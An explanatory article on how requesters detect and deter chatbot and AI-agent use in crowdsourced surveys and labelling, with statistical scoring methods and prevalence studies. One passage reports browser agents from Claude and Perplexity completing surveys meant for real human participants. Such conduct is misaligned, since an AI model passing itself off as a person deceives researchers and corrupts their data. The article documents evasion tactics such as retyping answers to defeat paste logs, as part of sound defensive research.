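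Workers can also evade the log by reading the chatbot's answer on another screen and typing it in. Xu and Malkin doubt that many would do this, because it saves no time. But the workers they suspected of using chatbots weren't saving time anyway, and someone who writes poor English would still get a more fluent answer by retyping the chatbot's. Honest workers can look suspicious too, for example if they draft a long answer in a word processor. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that home-made checks on typing speed or leaving the page wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

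How much these false alarms matter depends on how many workers cheat. Prolific gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its check on written answers. At that rate, if 1% of 10,000 submissions were AI-assisted, the check would produce about 59 false flags and at most 100 correct ones. If a third were AI-assisted, it would produce about 40 false flags and up to 3,333 correct ones. The flags could be good enough to act on in the second case, but would need a second look in the first.

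Logging also raises privacy concerns, because a full record includes everything a worker typed and then deleted. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to use several indicators together, and notes that data on the pattern of input is usually enough. Most of the rules above would need only the number of keystrokes and the length of each paste. But a requester who stores only these can't later check what a worker pasted.

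### Requests and obstacles

Since detection is uncertain, requesters also try to stop workers from using chatbots in the first place. The best experiment on this is the second half of *Prevalence and Prevention*, also from July 2023, which randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups. Some had no special instructions, some had to summarise the abstract in their own words, and some had to avoid ChatGPT and other AI models. The last group also received a warning that the researchers would be monitoring their work. Each of these groups was further split into people who saw ordinary text, people who saw the abstract as an image and people who couldn't copy or paste. An earlier version of the paper gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use for all nine:

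| Instruction | Ordinary text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

In this experiment, estimated chatbot use fell by almost half, from 27.6% to about 16%, only when the team combined the explicit ban with an obstacle. The ban alone lowered it to 24.0%, although researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that asking workers not to use AI halves the problem. Averaged across the other conditions, the ban reduced chatbot use by about six percentage points and either obstacle by about seven. The vaguer request to use one's own words made no clear difference. Each group had only about 80 people, so differences between groups given similar treatments could easily be chance.

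The ban changed how many workers admitted using ChatGPT much more than it changed the classifier's estimates of use. With ordinary text, the share who said they had used it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. Some workers may have stopped, but much of the drop more likely came from workers who kept using ChatGPT and became less willing to say so.

Prolific is more optimistic and tells researchers on its advice page that explicitly asking workers not to use AI, and explaining why, cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures come from the same experiment but count only workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use. The margins of error were wide (5–18% and 3–12%), so this comparison by itself is poor evidence that the ban worked.

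Xu and Malkin's version went further. A separate page explained that the study needed the real opinions of real people, and participants had to agree not to use AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. This result is also inconclusive, because none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. But asking takes almost no effort, and it may stop some agents as well as people. When Xu and Malkin had Claude's browser agent take the surveys, it completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary version and none of 30 with the request. Completed runs by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7.

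A request works better if it is clear about what it forbids. Of 120 researchers who gave Velutharambath and colleagues their opinion, 14 thought AI use by workers was never acceptable, while 22 had no objection to help with editing or grammar. Workers can't be expected to guess which view a researcher holds. For example, if workers have to give a short reason for a label, the instructions could allow spellcheckers and translation but forbid asking a chatbot for the reason or the label.

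Making chatbots harder to use has drawbacks that asking workers not to use them doesn't. Disabling paste on MTurk lowered suspected chatbot use, although Xu and Malkin had to measure it differently because their usual rules depend on pasting. But 29% of the answers in that group were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, or "traffic jam" when the topic was data policy. Another 14% of participants left no keystroke record, probably because they had tampered with the page's script. One of them submitted 72 words on why Ada Lovelace would be a good dinner companion. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled because disabling it gave them worse data. *Prevalence and Prevention* points out that blocking paste also removes a key sign of chatbot use. Blocking it might work better on a marketplace with more conscientious workers, but the milder request may already be enough there.

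Showing text as an image probably discourages chatbot use much less than it once did. In July 2023 a worker had to retype the abstract or find software to read it. Chatbots now accept screenshots, so a worker can get around the image in a few seconds.

Even a successful ban can lower the quality of the work. In the summarising experiment, workers told not to use AI kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms. The team suspects that these workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the original, although they were allowed to. Such reluctance would distort a study of how people summarise.

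### Incentives

A ban has little force if requesters pay for work that breaks it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had prohibited AI, and requesters paid for all of them. The prohibition appeared in the workers' exchanges with ChatGPT, so it was visible to them.

The time savings in the summarising experiment give a rough estimate of the rejection rate that would cancel a worker's financial gain from using a chatbot. If a chatbot saves a worker 21.9% of the time, the worker's hourly income falls back to its old level when requesters reject 21.9% of assisted submissions. A requester whose check caught 90% of the assisted submissions it was used on would have to inspect about a quarter of all submissions to reach that rate. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, requesters rejected 0.4% of assisted work. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing the account,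 which would deter an established worker at a much lower rejection rate, and it doesn't apply to people who use a chatbot to make up for poor English.

But Prolific tells researchers that a flag from one of these home-made techniques is not enough on its own to reject a submission. This rule protects workers from unreliable checks, though it does not reduce their financial incentive to use chatbots.

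Higher pay is one possible deterrent, and two of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues mentioned incentives such as fair pay and meaningful tasks. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, however, better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, even after adjusting for their length. This may be because harder tasks pay more and also lead more people to seek help. None of these studies randomly varied pay, so they can't show whether raising it would reduce chatbot use. Shorter tasks are another common suggestion, but Xu and Malkin found no more suspected chatbot use in their ten-minute survey than in their five-minute one.

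Prolific's main recommendation is to write questions that are easier to answer honestly than to pass to a chatbot. Instead of asking what people think of social media, a researcher can ask what they were hoping to find the last time they opened an app, and whether they found it. A worker who remembers can answer in a sentence. Such questions give workers less reason to cheat, but they don't reveal who did, because a chatbot can invent an equally plausible story. The approach suits surveys better than labelling, where the requester usually needs every worker to judge the same item. A labelling task could instead ask which words in a comment influenced the decision, which takes a person a few seconds after reading it.

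### What requesters do

In practice, requesters rely mostly on their own judgment. Of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey between August 2025 and March 2026, 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. These figures are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because researchers who had run into it were more likely to respond, and others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

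Among the 44, the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people. Fourteen had noticed strong similarities between different workers' answers, and nine had heard about chatbot use from the workers themselves. Only five had used an automated detector. Avoiding detectors made sense when most were poor, but it leaves many requesters relying on speed, which is a doubtful sign of chatbot use, and on an impression of style that they can't easily check.

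Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had found chatbot-written text, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those had taken precautions: 21 had warned workers, 19 had used attention checks, ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added a CAPTCHA. Half of the ten who had expected it but done nothing hadn't known what to do. Attention checks and CAPTCHAs do little to stop a real person from using a chatbot. The survey can't show how well any of these measures worked, because it describes the precautions only of researchers who found chatbot text anyway.

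Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded suspected answers from their data, 12 kept some but flagged them, and 11 set some aside to analyse separately. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, 7 withheld payment, and 13 took no action against workers (some did more than one of these).

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the suspected answers, and reporting how the researcher chose them. If both versions give the same result, it matters less whether every flag was correct. If they differ, the researcher can't simply trust the filtered version, because the filter may have removed the most fluent human writers along with the chatbots. Collecting a small comparison sample in person, or from an in-house group the researcher can supervise, would then be a better use of money than another round of filtering.

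## Scoring multiple-choice labels without knowing the right answers

Text classifiers and typing records are little use when a worker's whole answer is a click on "toxic". This is common, since about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed answer. One click reveals almost nothing about who made it, but if a worker labels 70 comments, the requester can compare those labels with other workers' labels for the same comments.

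### Estimating each worker's errors

The standard way of making this comparison is much older than online marketplaces. Dawid and Skene, who were interested in mistakes in patient records, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

Their model gives every worker an error table, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the worker might choose. An invented worker who is quick to call comments toxic might have this one:

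| True label | Worker says "toxic" | Worker says "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 95% | 5% |
| Not toxic | 30% | 70% |

If half of all comments are toxic, this worker is right 76% of the time when saying "toxic" and 93% of the time when saying "not toxic". A requester who knew everyone's table could therefore give each answer the weight it deserves:

$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij})$$

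Here $p_i(k)$ is the probability that item $i$'s true label is $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of all items with that label. The last term, $\theta_j(k, y_{ij})$, is the entry in worker $j$'s table for true label $k$ and the worker's answer, $y_{ij}$. The requester calculates the right-hand side for each possible label, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose half of all comments are toxic, one worker is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first worker labels a comment "toxic" and the other two label it "not toxic". The joint probability of these labels and the comment being toxic is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. For the comment being not toxic, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, although a majority vote would have labelled it "not toxic".

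In practice the requester knows neither the tables nor the true labels, but can use each to estimate the other:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and fill in each worker's table by counting how often the worker gave each answer.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item that is 80% likely to be toxic now counts as 0.8 of a toxic item and 0.2 of a harmless one.

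This procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), can produce implausible error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) avoids this by starting each row of a worker's table as if the worker had already given about eight answers, 60% of them correct.

The Dawid-Skene model can even make use of workers who are always wrong. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, simulated ten workers, three of whom answered every yes/no question wrongly. Majority voting became much less accurate, but a simple version of the model treated those three workers' answers as evidence for the opposite answer.

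### When copiers look like experts

Multiplying the workers' table entries together makes sense only if the workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Researchers still make this assumption where it is doubtful. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models and assumed that their errors were independent, although different models often make the same mistakes. It did start from 400 human labels, which ties the estimates partly to human judgment.

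Workers who copy from one chatbot violate the assumption completely. In the earlier example, five workers are each right 80% of the time, and three of them copy. The chatbot's answer wins every majority vote, so in step 2 the copiers appear to be right 100% of the time. The two independent workers agree with the chatbot on 68% of items, so they appear to be right only that often. Further rounds don't correct this, because the copiers' apparently perfect accuracy gives their answers all the weight.

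Even two copiers can cause this if half the comments are toxic and everyone labels many of them. The majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time. Judged against it, the copiers appear to be right 89% of the time and the three independent workers 79%. Those figures imply a 56% chance that the two copiers are right when they disagree with all three of the others. From then on the chatbot's answer wins on every item, and after more rounds the copiers again look perfect. The final labels are right 80% of the time, so the requester would have done better with a simple majority vote.

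Song and colleagues found the same in simulations. When three of ten equally accurate workers colluded, the simple Dawid-Skene model wrongly rated them as experts and did worse than majority voting. When five of the ten submitted the same random guess for every item, both methods labelled only about half the items correctly.

Song and colleagues' own method looks for pairs of workers who agree more often than their accuracy would explain. In the example, a pair who agree on every item instead of the expected 68% are either copying or far more accurate than they seem. With enough items, it was right more than 80% of the time even when half of the workers submitted the same random guesses.

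The method would be harder to apply on a marketplace. In the simulations every worker labelled every item, whereas two marketplace workers may have only a few items in common. The method also assumes that colluding workers always give the same label, but a chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It scores workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers.

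The simplest method pays two workers whenever their answers match, which can reward people for not reading. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and careful workers are right 90% of the time. Two careful workers agree on 82% of comments, but someone who always clicks "not toxic" agrees with a careful worker on 86%.

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh solved this problem for yes/no questions by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. The requester gives both workers a point if they agree on the same comment (the bonus item). The requester also compares one worker's answer on a second comment with the other's answer on a third (the penalty items), and subtracts a point if those match. A worker who always clicks "not toxic" matches a careful worker 86% of the time in both comparisons, so the average score is zero. Two careful workers match 82% of the time on the same comment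 and 76% on different ones, so they average 0.06.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 are closer to agreement than a 1 and a 5. If only exact matches counted, two graders could raise their scores by both reporting 1 whenever they thought the mark should be 1 or 2. The team's correlated agreement method instead counts two answers, $a$ and $b$, as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict:

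$$\Delta_{ab} = P(a,b) - P(a)P(b) > 0$$

In 325,523 peer assessments by students on online courses, the condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and none of the questions with more than three.

With correlated agreement, no strategy earns more on average than honest reporting, and answering without looking at the item earns nothing. But this guarantee assumes that workers can base their answers only on their own careful judgment. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, pointed out that students who grade essays can also see an essay's length or count its grammatical errors at a glance. If they all base their marks on that, they will agree closely without assessing the work. The team proved that no general-purpose method that relies only on people's reports can rule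 this out.

Workers can coordinate much better through a shared chatbot than through essay length. Suppose half of the comments are toxic and honest workers are right 80% of the time. Two honest workers agree on 68% of comments, compared with 50% by chance, so they score 0.18. Two workers who copy from the same chatbot agree on every comment and score 0.50, so a requester who paid by this score would pay them more than honest workers. Collusion is also a problem for newer uses of peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, and its proofs cover a single deceptive participant but not several working together.

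Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of answers against a trusted evaluator's, such as a teaching assistant's, and paying a flat rate for the rest. They showed that this takes fewer trusted evaluations than combining such checks with peer prediction. This method is much like using gold questions, and is similarly weak at detecting accurate copied answers and at scoring matters of opinion.

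### Removing the chatbot's contribution

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to deal with copying. (This is a different team from the one that ran the twelve tests for AI agents.) The requester has a language model label the same items, then rewards only the agreement between workers that the model's labels can't explain. The procedure has five steps:

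1. Label all the items, or a sample of them, with a model, and group them by the label it gives.
2. Within each group, work out which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance. For yes/no questions these are normally just the matching answers.
3. For each item a worker labelled, pick another worker who labelled it, and add a point if their answers agree.
4. Pick another item from the same group that the second worker labelled. Subtract a point if the first worker's answer on the original item agrees with the second worker's answer on this one.
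5. Average the points within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

Two honest workers can expect a score of

$$\text{score} = \sum_z P(z) \sum_{a,b:\,\Delta_{ab|z}>0} \Delta_{ab|z}, \qquad \Delta_{ab|z} = P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)P(b \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is the model's label and $P(z)$ is the share of items that received it. $P(a,b \mid z)$ is the share of those items on which one worker answers $a$ and the other $b$, and $P(a \mid z)$ is the share on which a worker answers $a$. The paper's formula sums absolute differences, which gives exactly twice this figure but ranks workers the same way.

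For example, among the comments that the model calls toxic, two honest workers might both say "toxic" on 50%, both say "not toxic" on 30%, and disagree on 20%. If the disagreements split evenly, each worker says "toxic" on 60% of these comments. By chance they would both say "toxic" 36% of the time and both say "not toxic" 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. They actually agree on 80%, so they score 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. Two workers who copy the model say "toxic" every time, so their actual agreement and their chance agreement are both 100%, and they score 0.

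The next table compares these two pairs with some others on the same group of comments.

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same comment | Agree by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Both copy the model exactly | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one copies the model | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| One honest, one clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both copy the model, but its answers vary on borderline comments | 90% | 82% | 0.08 |
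| Both copy a different model | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |

An honest worker earns nothing when compared with a copier. If 20% of the other workers copy, the honest worker's average falls only from 0.28 to about 0.22.

The last two rows show what can go wrong. In the first, 20% of the comments are borderline, and each copier's chatbot is equally likely to call these toxic or not. The copiers' answers vary on the same comments, so they agree slightly more than chance. In the final row, the copiers use a different chatbot from the requester's, and it calls only 70% of these comments toxic. The requester's grouping doesn't account for most of the copiers' agreement, so copiers compared with each other outscore the honest workers.

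The method's protection therefore depends on how well the requester's model predicts the copiers' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that if the requester's labels account for almost everything the copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth, honest work earns at least about as much as any form of cheating. They also prove that a weaker condition is enough against workers who simply copy or guess on some or all of their items. Within the groups, honest workers' answers must be more closely related to each other than copied answers are to each other or to honest ones.

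The team checked both conditions with five models on real labels. The stronger condition failed because a model's answers were still related to each other and to people's answers after grouping. The weaker condition nearly always held when the requester and the copiers used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on a set of preference ratings, where two sets of copied answers scored 0.256 with each other, while two people's answers scored 0.225.

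### Tests with simulated cheaters

For their main experiments, Zhang, Pang and colleagues used two sources of human labels. One has 3,459 comments on political news from August 2021, which MTurk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers labelled each comment, and the average worker labelled 73. The other has 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, which people from Prolific had rated from 0 (the first answer is clearly better) to 4 (the second is clearly better). Two ordinary workers and two experts rated each pair, and each person rated about 180 pairs on average.

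Nobody knew who had cheated in these datasets, so the researchers treated all the original workers as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. There were three kinds of cheater, each making up at most 20% of workers. The first copied a model's label for every item, the second picked answers at random in proportion to how common each answer was, and the third gave the most common answer 90% of the time.

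The researchers measured how well each method separated honest workers from cheaters using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows each method's average AUC when the copiers used GPT-4, with the 10th percentile across runs in brackets.

| Labels | Matching answers | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned score |
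|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

In the first three rows, the new method was only slightly better than ordinary correlated agreement. It gained much more on preferences, where it scored 0.85 and the best older method scored 0.70. In bad runs the older methods fell below 0.5, meaning they rated cheaters above honest workers. The team also tried counting only the matches that differed from the model's label, but on average this did no better than correlated agreement in any of the four rows.

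The large gain on preferences occurred only with GPT-4, however. The next table compares the conditioned score with Dawid-Skene for all five models.

| Model the copiers used | Preferences: Dawid-Skene | Preferences: conditioned score | Toxic: Dawid-Skene | Toxic: conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
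| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On preference labels, the 1979 Dawid-Skene method tied with the new method or beat it for every model except GPT-4. The weaker models probably rated answers so differently from people that workers who copied them stood out even under the older method. GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's more than two experts' ratings agreed with each other, so Dawid-Skene had little basis for marking them as unreliable. Current chatbots are more capable than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 result is the most relevant one for requesters today.

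It is also the only case where the weaker condition failed. The method may have worked anyway because copiers made up at most a fifth of the workers, so it mostly compared them with workers who did not copy rather than with each other. If so, it could do much worse on a marketplace where most workers copy.

An AUC of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to review, but it is too low for rejecting work automatically. If honest workers' and cheaters' scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that catches half of the cheaters would flag about 7% of honest workers, and one that catches 90% would flag about 43%. At an AUC of 0.94, the best result in the first table, the same catch rates would mean flagging about 1% and 18% of honest workers.

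Zhang, Pang and colleagues note that a few of the original workers may have been cheating, so some of the low scores counted as mistakes may be correct. The bigger uncertainty is whether real cheaters behave like the simulated ones, who copied every answer from one model with the same instructions as the requester's. Real workers write their own prompts and may use a chatbot only for the difficult comments.

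### Which model, and how much people add to it

A requester normally doesn't know which chatbot workers use. The team suggests calculating the score separately with each of several models and keeping each worker's lowest result. An honest worker should score reasonably well with every model, while a copier should score badly with at least one. This worked in a test in which each copier used one of two models and the requester had labels from both. It would be less reliable if workers used a model the requester hadn't included.

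Zhang, Pang and colleagues are less worried about cheaters who all use different models, because their answers would have less in common and older methods could detect them. That may now be too optimistic, because Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar errors. This similarity could also help the requester, since one good model may be a fair substitute for another.

Better models also leave less for the method to measure. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 99% of the time and honest workers do so 95% of the time, with independent errors. If both answers are equally common, two honest workers would agree on 90.5% of the items in each group, against 88.9% by chance. Their score would be 0.016, barely above a copier's zero. The method therefore suits questions on which people share some judgment that the model lacks, and such questions may be getting rarer.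 *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on material from 14 papers. In 11 of them, the models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did. People may still have something to add when agreement is high, but probably less.

Workers who combine their own judgment with a chatbot's are another difficulty. Someone who copies a random half of their answers from the chatbot would score about half as much as an honest worker, and could be hard to tell from an honest but careless one. More complicated mixtures, such as answering "toxic" whenever either the worker or the chatbot would, can sometimes score higher than honest work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues constructed an example but consider such strategies impractical, and didn't simulate them. Mixing may be more natural than they suggest. The people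 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment weren't planning to cheat, yet their labels moved a long way towards GPT-4's after they saw its suggestions.

Workers with sincere but unusual opinions can also score low, since the method rewards only judgments that other workers share. Being stricter than others lowers the score only a little. In the example, a worker who labels 80% of the comments "toxic", including every one that the other worker finds toxic, still scores 0.24. But someone who finds different comments toxic from everyone else would score close to zero, like a copier. If the requester wants to know what a small group finds offensive, it would be safer to compare members of that group with each other, as long as enough of them label the same comments.

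The method also needs a fair number of labels from each worker. In a rough calculation based on the same example, a copier would outscore an honest worker about 9% of the time if each had labelled 20 comments, and about 0.5% of the time if each had labelled 73. Real workers vary more than those in the example, so the true error rates would be higher. The cost of the model's labels is less of an obstacle, because the model doesn't have to label every item. With model labels for half the items, the conditioned score beat ordinary correlated agreement in almost every test, and labels for a fifth of them were sometimes enough when people and the model answered very differently.

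## How many submissions are machine-made

Published figures for Prolific alone range from zero to 68%. The company's own figure is one of the lowest: its check for AI agents has flagged 0.04% of more than a million submissions (Haycraft Mee, 2026, *Introducing authenticity checks*). The highest, from Sehgal and colleagues, is the share of regular ChatGPT users who had used it on at least one submission. Both figures can be right, because Prolific was looking for submissions made by agents, while Sehgal and colleagues counted people who had ever had help.

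| What the figure counts on Prolific | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a submission | 68% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Participants who tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question | 45% | Rilla and colleagues |
| Participants who said they had used AI to answer open questions | 34% | Zhang, Xu and Alvero |
| Workers who said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study | 11% | Sehgal and colleagues |
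| Participants whose keystrokes couldn't have produced their answers | 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* |
| Participants whose copying and pasting suggested a chatbot | 0–8% | Xu and Malkin |
| Submissions that failed at least one test for AI agents | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Submissions flagged as coming from AI agents | 0.04% | Haycraft Mee |

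The share of workers who have used a chatbot at least once is much higher than the share of submissions made with one, because regular workers make so many submissions. Workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study averaged nearly 1,750 each. If each worker had used a chatbot at random on one submission in 1,500, about 69% of them would have used one at least once.

That doesn't explain why some surveys found 8% or 9% when Sehgal and colleagues found 1%, because in a one-off survey each person makes one submission, so the two kinds of share are the same. The most likely explanation is that the surveys with higher figures required written answers, whereas Sehgal and colleagues' average covers everything the workers did on Prolific, including studies with nothing to write. Xu and Malkin cite two other estimates from written answers, both based on similarities in the text: about 21% of focus group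 participants and about 30% of open answers in crowdsourced surveys. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-rich crowd work at close to a third. The 2023 summarising task on MTurk, with its 33–46%, also involved writing. Small samples add to the spread, since Xu and Malkin's 8% is only four people.

Estimates also depend on the method of detection. For example, Pew Research Center's coding scheme for open answers has a "probable AI" category, which includes answers with obvious giveaways, such as "As an AI", and answers in an overly formal style that a person would be very unlikely to use. A researcher who counted only the giveaways would report a lower figure from the same data. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study of surveys that anyone can sign up for, found that removing bogus respondents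 generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

### What workers' ChatGPT histories show

Sehgal and colleagues could read workers' conversations with ChatGPT, so they didn't have to infer chatbot use from style or keystrokes. They started with 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier, unrelated study. In July and August 2026 they asked these workers for their Prolific records. 425 agreed, and 408 of them had usable submissions. These 408 workers had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

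The team first found 12,564 submissions (1.76%) during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge from each conversation and the study's title whether the conversation was about the task and whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content the study required. Explaining the instructions didn't count, nor did polishing an answer whose substance came from the worker.

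By this measure, ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author also coded a random 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88 of them. Correcting the model's mistakes could not raise the rate above 1.76%, which is what it would be if every overlapping conversation had been about the task.

Most of the help was brief. 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the worker spent on the study, which suggests that workers asked about particular questions and did the others themselves.

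The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions, and the top 10% made 78%. Without those 21 people, the share of submissions that were assisted would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that the 21 used ChatGPT on roughly 5% or 6% of their submissions. Only 13.5% of the 408 workers had help on at least 2% of theirs.

Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Assistance didn't increase detectably over the three years, which is surprising given how much chatbots improved.

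The study's estimate could be too low or too high. It covers only ChatGPT, but 312 of the 408 workers used another AI service more than once a month. If they got as much help from those services as from ChatGPT, the true rate would be about 2%. Workers could also have deleted conversations before donating their histories. However, the study recruited weekly ChatGPT users, who make up about 63% of Prolific workers according to a survey by the same team. If the other 37% never used ChatGPT on a submission, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be closer to 0.6%. The team also couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

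The effect of self-selection is harder to measure. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, 767 donated their chat histories, and a little over half of those later shared their Prolific records. People who cheat constantly have good reason to do neither. The second invitation didn't mention that people were chosen because of their earlier donation, and those who declined it used ChatGPT about as much as those who accepted. This suggests that self-selection wasn't a serious problem at the second stage, but it doesn't rule it out at the first. People who work through bought accounts are especially unlikely to share their chat histories, so the 1% is best read as a figure for established workers doing their own work under their own names.

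The same paper shows how much estimates of AI use depend on whether researchers ask workers about it or observe them. In July 2026 the team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. The others saw lists of statements, some of which included one about using AI, and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to reveal which ones. The difference in average counts between lists with and without the AI statement gave an estimate of 14.2%, not significantly higher than the direct answer.

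The chat histories suggest that both figures are too low. If 68% of weekly ChatGPT users have used it on a submission, and weekly users are 63% of workers, then at least 43% of workers have done so. This estimate is rough, since the workers who donated their histories were experienced and had more opportunities than most. But people may forget a single question they put to ChatGPT two years ago, and even a carefully anonymised survey would miss those uses.

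### AI agents on ten platforms

ChatGPT histories are a poor way to find AI agents, because someone who runs an agent may never open an ordinary chat. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms and checked directly for signs that software was operating the browser, backed up by six behavioural indicators. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents as agents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform.

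Even the MTurk submissions may not have come from AI agents. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, describes the flagged answers as "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty". When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure and far better than the flagged submissions. Gordon therefore thinks most of the flagged submissions came from scripted bots of a kind that has existed for decades.

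The study found that differences between the people on different platforms were several times larger than the effects of agents or of people using chatbots. Companies that recruit and manage their own workers supplied the best data on almost all of the seven quality measures, followed by mixed networks and then by services that draw respondents from many suppliers. The companies with their own workers charged the most, but their data cost the least per usable response. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote the study, had earlier told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform.

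These conclusions suit Prolific, which recruits its own workers. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Gordon and one other author work there, and a third, David Rothschild, used to advise the company. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them for their work on the study. Sean Westwood, whose survey-taking agent helped start the debate, turned down an invitation to collaborate. He objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers couldn't test its detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and wasn't involved, called the study "rigorous".

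In its published test, which was fairly small, the detector caught all 125 runs by five AI agents and flagged none of 124 people. Its false-positive rate could still be over 2%, which would more than account for all the flags outside MTurk. But Prolific's later figure largely rules out a rate that high, because if the check flagged only 0.04% of more than a million submissions, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.04% of the genuine ones.

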